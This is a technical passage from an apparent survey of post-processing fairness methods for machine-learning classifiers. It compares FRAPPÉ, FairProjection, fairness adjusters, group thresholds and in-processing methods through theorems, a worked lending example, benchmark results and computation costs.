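When FairProjection measures closeness by KL divergence, it multiplies the base probabilities by an exponential factor, which amounts to adding a term to the logit. FairProjection and FRAPPÉ differ in what the added term can depend on. Under statistical parity, FairProjection computes it from the base probabilities and the probability that the person belongs to each group, so two applicants who match on both get the same correction. FRAPPÉ can give them different corrections based on anything else in their files.

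To compare FRAPPÉ with FairProjection, Ţifrea and colleagues used random forests as base predictors and a version of MinDiff that targets equalized odds. They measured disparity as the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. FRAPPÉ's disparity was lower than FairProjection's by 53% on Adult, 37% on COMPAS, 32% on HSLS and 50% on ENEM, with an increase in prediction error of no more than 2%. Results were similar with logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, and the small network tended to give better trade-off curves between fairness and error than the linear module.

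These percentages are relative to disparities that may already be small. On HSLS, for example, Alghamdi and colleagues had reduced the measure from 0.17 to 0.04, and a further 32% reduction would be only 0.013. FRAPPÉ was also allowed slightly more error, so some of the reduction may come from choosing a different point on the trade-off curve.

The comparison is weak evidence of how well the module works when the sensitive attribute is missing. Alghamdi and colleagues included the attribute as a feature in their benchmarks. Ţifrea and colleagues took FairProjection's results from the same public code and followed the same instructions to train their base predictors, so their module may have received the attribute too.

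They also say that all earlier post-processing methods need the sensitive attribute at decision time. This is too strong, because FairProjection trains a classifier to estimate the attribute when it is not among the features. Ţifrea and colleagues object to such estimates on ethical grounds and because biased data can make them harmful. But a module that takes the whole file as input can use the same information without producing an explicit estimate.

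Another alternative, fairness reprogramming, alters the input instead of the output. It adds a learned border or patch to every image before the frozen model processes it. Ţifrea and colleagues found that FRAPPÉ performed about as well as reprogramming on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Reprogramming requires someone to design a suitable alteration for each kind of data, which is harder for a table of applicants than for a photograph.

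### What the module learned

To see what determined FRAPPÉ's corrections, Ţifrea and colleagues measured how strongly they correlated with each feature among people of the same gender (for Adult) or race (for COMPAS). A correction based only on group would be the same for everyone in the group, so it would show no correlation. FRAPPÉ's corrections correlated strongly with marital status, age and education on Adult, and with the number of prior offences on COMPAS.

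Ţifrea and colleagues see this as an advantage. These features help predict the outcome, so the module can use them to choose whose score to change while losing as little accuracy as possible. The researchers attribute the better results against FairProjection to this flexibility.

It also means two women with the same base score can get different corrections because one of them is married. The lender never asks for the applicant's sex, but the module responds to features that partly reveal it. Marital status is itself a sensitive attribute, and American credit law forbids lenders to discriminate based on it.

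Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined this problem for rules that use group labels in training but not in decisions. They simulated an employer that had hired only on work experience. On average, men had more experience and women had longer hair. They then trained a rule of this kind to equalize hiring rates between men and women. The rule nearly equalized them, but it did so by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, while some less experienced men with long hair gained offers.

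The effect also appeared in graduate admissions data from an American university, to which the researchers had added artificial discrimination against women. Although the other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance, the attribute-blind rule changed 43 admissions to rejections. Five of those 43 applicants were women whose files resembled those of male applicants.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for statistical parity, group thresholds are at least as accurate as any attribute-blind rule with the same approval rates. Group thresholds preserve the ranking within each group, so a less qualified woman is never admitted ahead of a more qualified one. In the admissions data, the attribute-blind method could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Group thresholds raised it to about 100% of men's and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

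This result is compatible with FRAPPÉ's advantage over group-based corrections, because the proof assumes that the score is the true probability of the outcome given all the features and the group. A real random forest only approximates this probability, so a module that uses the features may do better. FairProjection is also not the most accurate possible group-based rule, since it minimises the change in probabilities instead of the number of mistakes.

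The correlations alone don't show whether FRAPPÉ harms some members of the group it is meant to help. Ţifrea and colleagues reported the strength of each correlation but not its direction, so we don't know whether married women gained or lost. A lender could find out by comparing the corrections for married and unmarried women with similar base scores. This is easier than with in-processing because the correction is a separate number, and the weights of a linear module show what each feature contributes to it.

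### The fairness adjuster and its error bound

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, proposed nearly the same objective and tried to bound what the module loses by not seeing the labels. They call the module a fairness adjuster. If $L$ is the prediction loss and $g$ is the correction, the adjuster minimises

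$$L(f+g,\;f)+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}(f+g).$$

The base predictor's output $f$ replaces the true label. For classification, the base predictor's probability serves as the label, and the correction is added to the logit.

Their penalty comes from adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method that trains two models against each other. One model, the adversary, predicts a person's group from the score. The other adjusts the scores to make those predictions less accurate. When the adversary does no better than chance, the scores contain little usable information about the group.

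To compare the adjuster with joint training, let $h_i$ be the prediction for person $i$ from a model trained for accuracy and fairness together. The bound on the adjuster's additional squared error is

$$\text{extra error}\;\le\;2\sum_i(f_i-y_i)\big(g_i-(h_i-f_i)\big).$$

The first bracket is the base predictor's error. The second is the difference between the adjuster's correction and the change that joint training would have made. The proof assumes that both methods reach the same level of fairness, that the adjuster is flexible enough to reproduce the jointly trained model, and that every model reaches its best possible solution. Under these assumptions the adjuster could reproduce the jointly trained model, so its solution must be at least as close to the base predictor as that model is. Expanding the squared errors then gives the bound.

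It is small under any of three conditions:

- The base predictor is very accurate, so the first bracket is close to zero.
- The adjuster makes nearly the same changes as joint training, so the second bracket is close to zero.
- The base predictor's errors are uncorrelated with the difference between the two sets of changes, so the products cancel out in the sum.

The third condition is the most useful. A base predictor with few errors leaves little to lose, and the second condition assumes most of what the lender wants to know. The third holds exactly in linear regression, because the errors are uncorrelated with every feature and so with any linear correction. Eberhard and colleagues prove that the two methods therefore give the same result for linear regression if the penalty is convex and no feature is a linear combination of the others.

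In the loan example, the condition fails if applicants in group 2 could actually repay 7 on average, although the base predictor's average for them is 6. To halve the predicted gap, the adjuster moves each group by 1, to averages of 9 and 7. Joint training uses the labels, which average 7 for group 2, so it would choose 9.5 and 7.5. The gap is 2 either way, but the adjuster's mean squared error is higher by 0.25, which is within the bound of 0.5. The adjuster lowers group 1's scores too much because it relies on the base predictor's average for group 2, which is too low.

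A lender that has only the finished score can't calculate the bound, because that requires the jointly trained model. If it has outcomes and group labels, it can still check whether the base predictor's errors average to zero in each group. The bound applies only to the data used for fitting. It doesn't guarantee similar error on new applicants, or similar predictions for any one person.

Eberhard and colleagues tested the adjuster on German credit records, Adult and COMPAS, using gradient-boosted trees. They repeated five-fold cross-validation with 50 random seeds. For each method they chose the penalty strength that brought the ratio of favourable predictions between the two groups close to 1.

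| Dataset | Accuracy: base predictor | Accuracy: adversarial debiasing | Accuracy: fairness adjuster | Ratio: base predictor | Ratio: adversarial debiasing / adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 70.55% | 69.80% | 69.77% | 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Adult | 80.36% | 78.02% | 77.95% | 0.00 | 1.03 / 1.05 |
| COMPAS | 66.29% | 65.88% | 65.84% | 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.01 |

The adjuster's accuracy was at most 0.07 percentage points lower than that of adversarial debiasing. The ratio of zero for Adult means that the base predictor predicted a high income for essentially no women, so the correction on that dataset was large. The bound was close to zero on all three datasets, which fits the third condition.

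The paper describes these results as equalized odds, but a ratio of 1 between favourable rates is statistical parity, so they provide little information about error rates. The experiment supports separating the two stages, but it doesn't test whether the second can be much smaller than the first, because the adjuster was a gradient-boosted model with the same settings as the base predictor.

### Limiting the number of changed decisions

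KL divergence and squared error measure how far scores move, not how many decisions change. With a cutoff of 620, raising 1,000 scores from 605 to 615 changes no decisions, while raising ten scores from 615 to 625 changes ten.

*Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of changed decisions matters because organisations often pay experts to validate a model before using it. If a fairness correction changes many decisions, the experts may have to repeat some of that work. The paper's method, COMMOD, penalises changes to the base predictor's decisions and explains the changes it makes. It doesn't need the sensitive attribute at decision time. In the paper's experiments, COMMOD matched existing methods on fairness and accuracy while changing fewer decisions.

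They also proved how best to use a limited number of changes. To bring the ratio of two groups' approval rates as close to 1 as possible, all the changes should go in one direction until the rates are equal. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants in group 1 and 40 of 100 in group 2, and can change ten decisions. Ten new approvals in group 2 raise the ratio from 0.50 to 0.63. Ten new rejections in group 1 raise it to 0.57, and five of each raise it to 0.60. The result doesn't take accuracy into account, so the best choice in practice may differ.

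A related method in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) multiplies the base predictor's logit by a learned factor instead of adding a term to it. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so when that is the cutoff, only a negative factor reverses the decision.

### Averaging two models instead of adding a term

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, keep FRAPPÉ's objective but replace the added term with a weighted average of two models:

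$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=\alpha\,f_{\text{base}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{simple}}(x)$$

The second model is simple and uses very few features. Zhao and Ng choose the smallest set of features that keeps this model's disparity below a fixed limit. For Adult this was years of education alone, and for COMPAS it was the severity of the charge. The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and can be the same for everyone or depend on the person's features. The developer can fit the simple model together with the weight, or start from an existing fairer model and fit only the weight.

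The main change is that a score can move no further than the simple model's score, whereas FRAPPÉ's added term has no such limit. For example, if an applicant has a base score of 605 and the simple model gives her 640, equal weights produce a new score of 622.5, which passes a cutoff of 620. If the simple model gave her 610, no weight could raise her score above 610, so she would miss the cutoff.

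Zhao and Ng point out that averaging two probabilities always gives a valid probability. This is little advantage in classification, because FRAPPÉ adds its correction to the logit, which also always gives a valid probability. It matters more in survival analysis, where a model predicts the probability that an event, such as a patient's death, has not happened by each point in time. That curve must start at 1 and never rise. The average of two valid curves always meets both requirements, whereas a curve with an arbitrary term added to it may not.

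Experiments on eight datasets gave mixed results. On Adult, neither FRAPPÉ nor the weighted average was consistently better. On COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, the version that fits the simple model together with feature-dependent weights reached a smaller statistical parity gap than FRAPPÉ, with little loss of accuracy. On data about medical insurance charges, FRAPPÉ barely changed the disparity. Feature-dependent weights reduced it when the base predictor was a neural network but not when it was a random forest.

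The German credit test set had only 200 people, so a few changed decisions could noticeably shift the measured gap. Zhao and Ng also tried four versions of their method at many values of $\lambda$, which gave it more chances to beat competing methods that they ran at a single setting.

Zhao and Ng warn that even the few features they selected may be proxies for gender or race. A proxy is easier to spot in a one-feature model, since a lender can check how that feature differs between groups before using it.

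## When a later correction does as well as fair training

FRAPPÉ and the fairness adjuster have been proven exactly equivalent to fair training only for simple models such as linear regression. An older result covers group thresholds on any kind of model, but it depends on how close the model's score is to the best possible score.

$R^*$ is an applicant's true probability of repaying, given her group and everything in her file. A model trained to minimise squared error would output $R^*$ if it had unlimited data and could take any form. Hardt and colleagues proved that a lender needs only $R^*$ and the applicant's group to make the best possible fair decisions. The result holds for any fairness definition that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, including statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

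The proof starts with a model trained for fairness that decides on each applicant from her whole file. Just before the decision, we swap her file for that of another applicant, picked at random from people in her group with the same $R^*$. The decision now depends only on $R^*$ and the group. Each group's approval and error rates stay the same, because among people with the same probability of repaying, nothing else in the file helps to predict who will repay. A rule based on $R^*$ and the group can therefore match any fair model's approval and error rates in each group, however it was trained.

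Real scores only approximate $R^*$, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the loss from starting with an imperfect score $\hat R$. For equalized odds and equal opportunity,

$$\text{loss of the corrected rule}\;\le\;\text{loss of the best fair rule}+2\sqrt2\;d(\hat R,R^*).$$

Among people in one group with the same outcome, the share who score above a cutoff can differ between $\hat R$ and $R^*$. The largest such difference, over all groups, outcomes and cutoffs, is $d$. Because $d$ depends only on these shares, it can be small even when the two scores disagree about individuals. If $d$ is one percentage point, the corrected rule's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair rule. Nobody knows $R^*$, so a lender cannot calculate $d$ and has to judge from experience whether its score is good enough.

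### Two ways a base predictor can lose what the correction needs

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs two cases where the correction fails badly. Both use the same population, in which the group predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature does. The group is wrong a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and the feature is wrong $2\varepsilon$ of the time.

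Suppose $\varepsilon=0.05$ and the feature is a payment record, either good or poor. Half of all applicants would repay. Group 1 contains 95% of those who would repay, and group 2 contains 95% of those who would default. In both groups, 90% of repayers have a good record and 90% of defaulters have a poor one.

| Group | Payment record | True probability of repaying | Most accurate yes/no rule | Separate cutoffs on the probability |
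|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 99.4% | Approve | Approve |
| 1 | Poor | 67.9% | Approve | Reject |
| 2 | Good | 32.1% | Reject | Approve |
| 2 | Poor | 0.6% | Reject | Reject |

A base predictor trained only to give the right yes-or-no answer approves all of group 1, rejects all of group 2, and is wrong 5% of the time. A fairness module given only this answer and the group must approve the same share of both groups at random to satisfy equalized odds, so half of its decisions are wrong. Deciding by payment record alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10% of the time.

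The same thing happens with hinge loss, which developers use to train support vector machines. If the outcome is $y=+1$ or $-1$ and the score is $s$, the hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-ys)$. A score of 0 has a loss of 1, and a score of magnitude 1 with the wrong sign has a loss of 2. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the best fair predictor has a hinge loss of at most $4\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 here. They also proved that the corrected predictor has a loss of 1, which is no better than scoring everyone 0.

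In both versions, the base predictor's scores omit how certain each prediction is. Minimising hinge loss pushes each score to $+1$ or $-1$, whichever is more likely to be right, so someone with a 99.4% chance of repaying gets the same score as someone with a 67.9% chance. If the base predictor had output probabilities, the lender could have set cutoffs of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 2, which reproduce the payment-record rule exactly, as the last column shows.

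This failure is fairly easy to avoid. Woodworth and colleagues note that the guarantee holds not just for squared error but for any strictly convex loss, which includes the usual loss for logistic regression and neural networks. The lender mostly needs to worry if its vendor supplies only a yes or no. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) proved that correcting such an answer for equalized odds can never beat in-processing that uses the same loss and all the features. The correction has to treat everyone in a group with the same answer alike, a restriction in-processing doesn't have. Tang and Zhang point out that this doesn't contradict Hardt and colleagues, whose theorem starts from a score that carries more information than a yes or no.

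The second counterexample is harder to fix. Here the base predictor does minimise squared error, but only among linear models that use a single feature. The best such model uses the group, with a squared error of 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for the payment record. To satisfy equalized odds, the module must then give everyone the same score, which raises the squared error to 0.25. In general, the best fair one-feature model has a squared error of at most $2\varepsilon-4\varepsilon^2$, while the corrected model always has 0.25. Woodworth and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models with a tight limit on the total size of their weights.

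This time the base predictor has discarded the payment record, and no choice of cutoffs can recover it. A lender could face a milder version with a scorecard that a vendor has cut down to a handful of features. However, the proof assumes that the module's only inputs are the score and the group. A module that takes the whole file as input, as FRAPPÉ's does, could still use the payment record in the decision.

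Woodworth and colleagues concluded that training has to account for fairness. They also objected that no method can learn $R^*$ from a finite sample for every possible population. But their own procedure still ends with a correction. It trains a model on half of the data under an approximate fairness constraint, then uses the other half to correct the remaining disparity.

### What the best fair rule looks like

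Later theory makes it clearer when a score is enough. For statistical parity, the best rule follows from a short calculation. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an applicant with file $x$ repays, $q_a(x)$ the probability that she belongs to group $a$, and $p_a$ that group's share of all applicants. If the lender approves file $x$ with probability $h(x)$, then

$$\text{error rate}=\text{constant}-\mathbb E\big[h(x)\,(2\eta(x)-1)\big],$$

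$$\text{approval gap}=\mathbb E\Big[h(x)\Big(\frac{q_1(x)}{p_1}-\frac{q_2(x)}{p_2}\Big)\Big].$$

Let $\mu$ be the number of errors the lender will accept to reduce the gap by one unit. It should then approve an applicant when

$$2\eta(x)-1\;>\;\mu\Big(\frac{q_1(x)}{p_1}-\frac{q_2(x)}{p_2}\Big).$$

If the lender knows the group, each $q_a$ is 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to two cutoffs, $\tfrac12+\mu/(2p_1)$ for group 1 and $\tfrac12-\mu/(2p_2)$ for group 2. If the lender does not know the group, it needs $q_a(x)$ as well as the score. Suppose the groups are equally large, $\mu$ is 0.05, and two applicants each have a 48% chance of repaying. Based on their files, one has a 90% chance of belonging to group 2 and the other has a 20% chance. The rule approves the first and rejects the second. No cutoff on the score alone could separate them, so an attribute-blind module has to use other features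 too.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives rules of this kind for several fairness definitions and any permitted level of disparity, whether or not the lender knows the applicant's group when deciding. If the lender does know the group, the best rule under statistical parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates is a separate threshold for each group.

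They also showed how to reach the best rule from each stage of the pipeline. A developer can change how often each combination of group and outcome appears in the training data, weight mistakes differently for each group during training, or estimate the probabilities as usual and then move the cutoffs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three lead to the same decisions. In-processing therefore has no advantage in principle when the lender knows the group and has a good probability estimate. Any advantage in practice depends on how well each method performs with limited data and imperfect models, which only experiments can measure.

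### How Cruz and Hardt made the comparison fair

By 2023, many papers had reported in-processing and pre-processing methods that beat group thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argued that two errors had distorted these comparisons.

One mistake was to compare methods at different levels of disparity. Developers usually set group thresholds to equalize error rates exactly, while rival methods left some disparity and kept more accuracy. The linear program with a tolerance, described earlier, avoids this mistake by letting the thresholds leave as much disparity as the rival methods do.

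The other error was to compare methods that started from different underlying models. If a researcher compares a gradient-boosted model trained to be fair with a corrected logistic regression, the first may do better only because gradient boosting predicts better. To remove this error, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which is roughly post-processing in reverse. It keeps the scores of a model trained to be fair and chooses new group thresholds for accuracy alone.

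Some invented figures show how this works:

| Step | Accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, uncorrected | 78.0% | 30 points |
| The same, corrected to exact equality | 74.0% | 0 points |
| Fair gradient boosting, as trained | 77.0% | 5 points |
| Logistic regression, corrected to a 5-point gap | 75.5% | 5 points |
| Fair gradient boosting, unprocessed | 80.0% | 28 points |
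| The same scores, corrected back to a 5-point gap | 77.2% | 5 points |

The usual comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ in both disparity and type of model. At equal disparity, the fair model is still more accurate, by 77.0% to 75.5%. Unprocessing shows that this lead comes from the type of model, because with no constraint on either, gradient boosting is more accurate than logistic regression, by 80.0% to 78.0%. Correcting the unprocessed model back to a disparity of five points gives the same accuracy as the fair model.

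On the data used to set the thresholds, this last step can't do worse than the fair model, because the fair model's cutoff is one of the choices. Cruz and Hardt tested their stronger prediction that the model with the highest accuracy before correction would, once corrected, match or beat every other model at every level of disparity.

### Eleven thousand models

They tested this on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, using the four largest racial groups in the data. They repeated the tasks with only white and black respondents and added a task from a survey of medical spending, for a total of 11 evaluations on six datasets.

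Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods in each evaluation. Four were ordinary models: gradient boosting, random forest, a neural network and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these models with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. Cruz and Hardt trained each method with 50 randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per evaluation and 11,000 in all, so each rival method had many chances to be tested with good settings.

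They trained 1,000 models on 60% of the records and unprocessed them all on another 20%. They then picked the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and fitted group thresholds to its scores at tolerances 0.01 apart. They used the last 20% for testing. This design avoids two of the problems in Narla's tests, which set cutoffs on training records and included racial groups with only a handful of people.

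In every evaluation, the corrected model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The smallest of the five census test sets has about 120,000 records, so the margin of error on accuracy is about a quarter of a percentage point, which is small enough to reveal a large advantage for in-processing if there were one.

Among the rival methods, two in-processing ones, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, did best. Exponentiated gradient repeatedly retrains a model with different weights on the records, and FairGBM adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting. The pre-processing methods did poorly. One, learned fair representations, reached low disparity but lost a lot of accuracy.

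Cruz and Hardt base their explanation on the theorem. Gradient boosting predicts very well from tables of this kind, so its scores are probably close to $R^*$. Cruz and Hardt also found no sign of Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples in the data.

### What the result does not cover

The most accurate model was not always one that a developer had trained for accuracy alone:

| Census task | Records | Most accurate model after unprocessing |
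|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Ordinary gradient boosting |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with pre-processing |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with pre-processing |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with in-processing |

So on three of the five tasks, the base predictor came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt had undone that method's effect on the decisions before adding their own correction. They argue that such a method can do better only by finding more accurate scores. It may have done so because it used more computation, or because the constraint happened to improve predictions on new data.

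Chance may also have played a part. Only 50 of the 300 gradient-boosted models in each evaluation were trained without a fairness method, so if all six versions were about equally good, a fairness method would usually come first. A strict two-stage pipeline would start from the best ordinary model, which on these three tasks was less accurate on the validation data than the best model overall. The result is therefore strong evidence for correcting the best available score, but slightly weaker evidence for ignoring fairness during training.

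The study also covers only tables of survey data, not images or text. It measures disparity by equalized odds, so it doesn't show what would happen under statistical parity, although the theory suggests a similar result. The winning method's thresholds require knowing the person's group at decision time. A lender that can't ask for this information can't use that method, and the experiment doesn't show which of the methods it can use would perform best.

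Cruz and Hardt left out two standard datasets, COMPAS and German credit, because both have collection or coding errors and German credit is also small. Eberhard and colleagues tested the fairness adjuster on both of these datasets and on Adult. Their finding of nearly equal accuracy agrees with Cruz and Hardt's, but it provides weaker support than three independent datasets normally would.

### When the module does not know the group

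FRAPPÉ doesn't need group membership at decision time, so it addresses the case that Cruz and Hardt left open. Ţifrea and colleagues compared several in-processing methods with fairness modules that used the same penalties. For equal opportunity, statistical parity and equalized odds, the two approaches had similar trade-off curves on all their datasets, even when the module was far simpler than the in-processing model.

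Unlike Cruz and Hardt's comparison, this one holds the penalty fixed and changes only the stage at which the developer applies it, so it isolates the effect of the split. It doesn't show that either version is the best method. The evidence is weaker for the crime data, where the penalty is hard to optimise and results varied widely between random seeds. When only some records had group labels, in-processing did worse than FRAPPÉ on Adult.

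The main contrary result comes from *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), which compared a FRAPPÉ-style module with MinDiff training on a classifier that detects toxic comments. The classifier works from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. Neither method used group labels at decision time. Both narrowed the gap in false positive rates between groups without a large loss of performance, but MinDiff, the in-processing method, generally gave a better trade-off between fairness and performance.

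Cruz and Hardt's finding does not conflict with this, because their thresholds depend on group membership and their scores came from models that suit the data well. Here the base predictor was probably far from the best possible. The paper acknowledges that its classifiers performed worse than the baselines published with the same dataset, so it is doubtful that the condition behind Hardt and colleagues' bound holds.

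The conflict with FRAPPÉ is more puzzling. The base predictor was a logistic regression on the embeddings, which is the kind of model that FRAPPÉ's equivalence proof covers. If in-processing and the module also used logistic regressions on the same embeddings, and all three were trained to the exact minimum on the same data, the two curves would coincide. The curves differ, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

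There are several possible explanations. The base predictor may have stopped short of the minimum, as often happens when developers stop training early or penalise large weights to avoid overfitting. Its errors could then correlate with features of the text, in which case Eberhard and colleagues' bound allows a large loss. The module may also have been less flexible or harder to optimise than the model trained with in-processing.

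The paper doesn't test these explanations. One test would be to give the base predictor, the module and the in-processing model the same form and features, train all three to convergence, and see whether the difference disappears. If it did, that would suggest the problem was a poorly fitted base predictor rather than the split pipeline. The study used one family of language models, one English dataset and one fairness definition, so it can't show how often in-processing would do better on text.

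### Newer evidence

The theory above shows that a second step can reach the same optimum as in-processing if the score already contains everything relevant to the outcome and the lender knows the group. Optimising accuracy and fairness simultaneously therefore needn't help, although Ferrara still gives it as the reason for in-processing's supposed advantage.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that post-processing also does well in a harder setting, where models are trained on synthetic records. A program generates these records from real ones, with enough random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. The noise distorts the relationships between features, groups and outcomes. Post-processing still gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than pre-processing or in-processing, for both statistical parity and equal opportunity. Its advantage over pre-processing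 was small but consistent. In 11,088 paired comparisons, a combined measure of distance from ideal fairness and accuracy was 0.020 lower on average with post-processing.

The researchers also repeated the benchmark tests with calibration data that met the same privacy standard, in case post-processing had won because it set its corrections on real held-out data. They tuned two in-processing methods in case the default settings had held them back. Tuning improved some results but left the overall ranking unchanged. Training on distorted data puts in-processing at a particular disadvantage, because a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on synthetic records and violate it on real people. For this reason, the benchmark is not a replication of Cruz and Hardt's study.

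Combining in-processing with post-processing might beat using either alone if they corrected different problems, as Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure would suggest. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* tested this on the ENEM exam data and the census income task by training a model with in-processing until its disparity fell below a set level, then applying post-processing. The combination improved results slightly in some cases, but it generally performed between the two methods used separately.

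## What the split saves in computation

A lender that wants to compare three fairness goals at eight points each on the trade-off curve has to train 24 models with in-processing, because every point is a separate model. With a two-stage pipeline, it trains the base predictor once and fits 24 modules to the same scores. Let $C$ be the cost of one full training, $c$ the cost of fitting one module, $k$ the number of goals and $m$ the number of settings per goal. The totals are

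$$\text{in-processing}=kmC,\qquad \text{two-stage}=C+kmc.$$

If a full training takes an hour and a module takes three minutes, in-processing needs 24 hours and the two-stage pipeline needs 2.2 hours, or 10.9 times less. In general, the saving is a factor of

$$\frac{kmC}{C+kmc}=\frac{km}{1+km\,(c/C)}.$$

This is always less than both $km$ and $C/c$, so a module that takes half as long as a full training run cannot reduce computation by more than a factor of two.

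| Module's cost as a share of a full training | Saving with 1 point | With 8 points | With 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 7.7 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 200% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Figures below 1 mean that the two-stage pipeline uses more computation. This is always so with one point, so a lender with a single goal and a setting it already knows saves no computation from the split. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, argue for correcting models afterwards partly because there are many fairness definitions to choose from and every training uses energy.

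### Retraining the base predictor

A new base predictor produces different scores, so the lender has to refit the module too. If the lender repeats the full 24-point comparison at each update, both totals grow in proportion and the saving stays at a factor of 10.9. More likely, the lender makes the comparison once and keeps the goal and setting it chose. Each later update then takes 60 minutes with in-processing and 63 minutes with the two-stage pipeline.

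| Base predictor retrained | In-processing, first year | Two-stage, first year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 hours | 2.2 hours | 10.9 |
| Monthly | 35 hours | 13.8 hours | 2.5 |
| Weekly | 75 hours | 55.8 hours | 1.3 |
| Daily | 388 hours | 384.4 hours | 1.01 |

The saving therefore depends on whether fairness goals change more often than the predictor. A lender that keeps its predictor for a year but revises its fairness tolerance every month needs 12 hours of computation with in-processing and 1.6 hours with a module.

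### Measured times for a whole trade-off curve

Ţifrea and colleagues timed two in-processing methods on the Adult dataset against FRAPPÉ modules that used the same penalties. The FRAPPÉ times include training the base predictor.

| Penalty | In-processing | FRAPPÉ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinDiff, for equal opportunity | 85.4 minutes | 11.7 minutes | 7.3 |
| A penalty for statistical parity | 113.4 minutes | 14.8 minutes | 7.7 |

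Each time is the total for 80 runs, one for each combination of eight values of $\lambda$ and ten random seeds. The runs were done one after another on a machine with 32 processors. The model was the network with three hidden layers, and the module was linear.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how long one module took to train. An in-processing run with MinDiff took 64 seconds on average. If the base predictor took about as long, each module took about 8 seconds, or an eighth of a full training. That is a large share for a linear module with less than a thousandth of the network's parameters. Much of the time probably goes to reading the records and calculating the penalty, which every fit still has to do. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to $c/C$.

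Using ten seeds let the researchers estimate how much the curves vary, but it also makes the speedup look larger by spreading the training time of one base predictor over 80 modules. A lender that ran each value of $\lambda$ once would need about 8.5 minutes with in-processing and 2.1 minutes with FRAPPÉ, a speedup of about four times. Even over all 80 runs, the MinDiff saving was only an hour and a quarter on one machine.

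Ţifrea and colleagues found that FairProjection took about as long as FRAPPÉ on the same hardware. Fitting FRAPPÉ's module also took roughly the same amount of computation whether the base predictor was a random forest, gradient-boosted trees or a logistic regression.

### Measured times for a single model

Cruz and Hardt timed individual models when they compared group thresholds with other methods. Adding thresholds to plain gradient boosting took little extra time. Most of that extra time went to computing scores for the records used to set the thresholds, and solving the linear program usually took only a few seconds. A lender can store those scores and solve the program again for each new tolerance, so $c/C$ is close to zero and the saving is close to $km$.

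Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as plain gradient boosting on the income and health insurance tasks. Across all the datasets, exponentiated gradient and grid search, a related method that tries a range of penalty weights, took between 10 and 100 times as long. They also needed more memory, so Cruz and Hardt gave these jobs 64 gigabytes, while other jobs got at least 16. The median job took 10.3 minutes, but a few slow methods raised the average to 112 minutes. The whole study used 20,526 processor hours.

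In-processing can be faster than this. FairGBM, one of the two best in-processing methods in the study, took only slightly longer than plain gradient boosting. For a single setting, it takes about as much computation as thresholding. It takes more only when the lender wants several settings, because each one requires training a separate model.

### Why exponentiated gradient trains so many models

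The method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns one fair training into a series of ordinary trainings in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. It therefore works with almost any type of model, but the developer doesn't know in advance which weights will produce a fair result.

Suppose the goal is statistical parity. The constraints say that no group's approval rate may be too far above or below the overall rate. Each constraint $j$ has a weight $\lambda_j$, and the method repeats these steps:

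1. Train a model that minimises errors plus the weighted violations. If the constraint on group 2's low approval rate has a large weight, rejecting someone in group 2 becomes more expensive.
2. Measure how far the new model violates each constraint, and add a multiple of that amount to a running total $\theta_j$.
3. Calculate new weights from the totals, where $B$ limits their sum:

$$\lambda_j=B\,\frac{e^{\theta_j}}{1+\sum_i e^{\theta_i}}$$

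4. Average all the models so far and check whether the average is close enough to the best solution. If not, start again with the new weights.

In the first round, the weights on "too high" and "too low" are equal and cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary one. It approves too few people in group 2, so the weight on "too low" rises, and the next model may approve too many. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player chooses models and the other raises the weight on whichever constraint the models violate. The models may continue to alternate between approving too few and too many, but their average converges.

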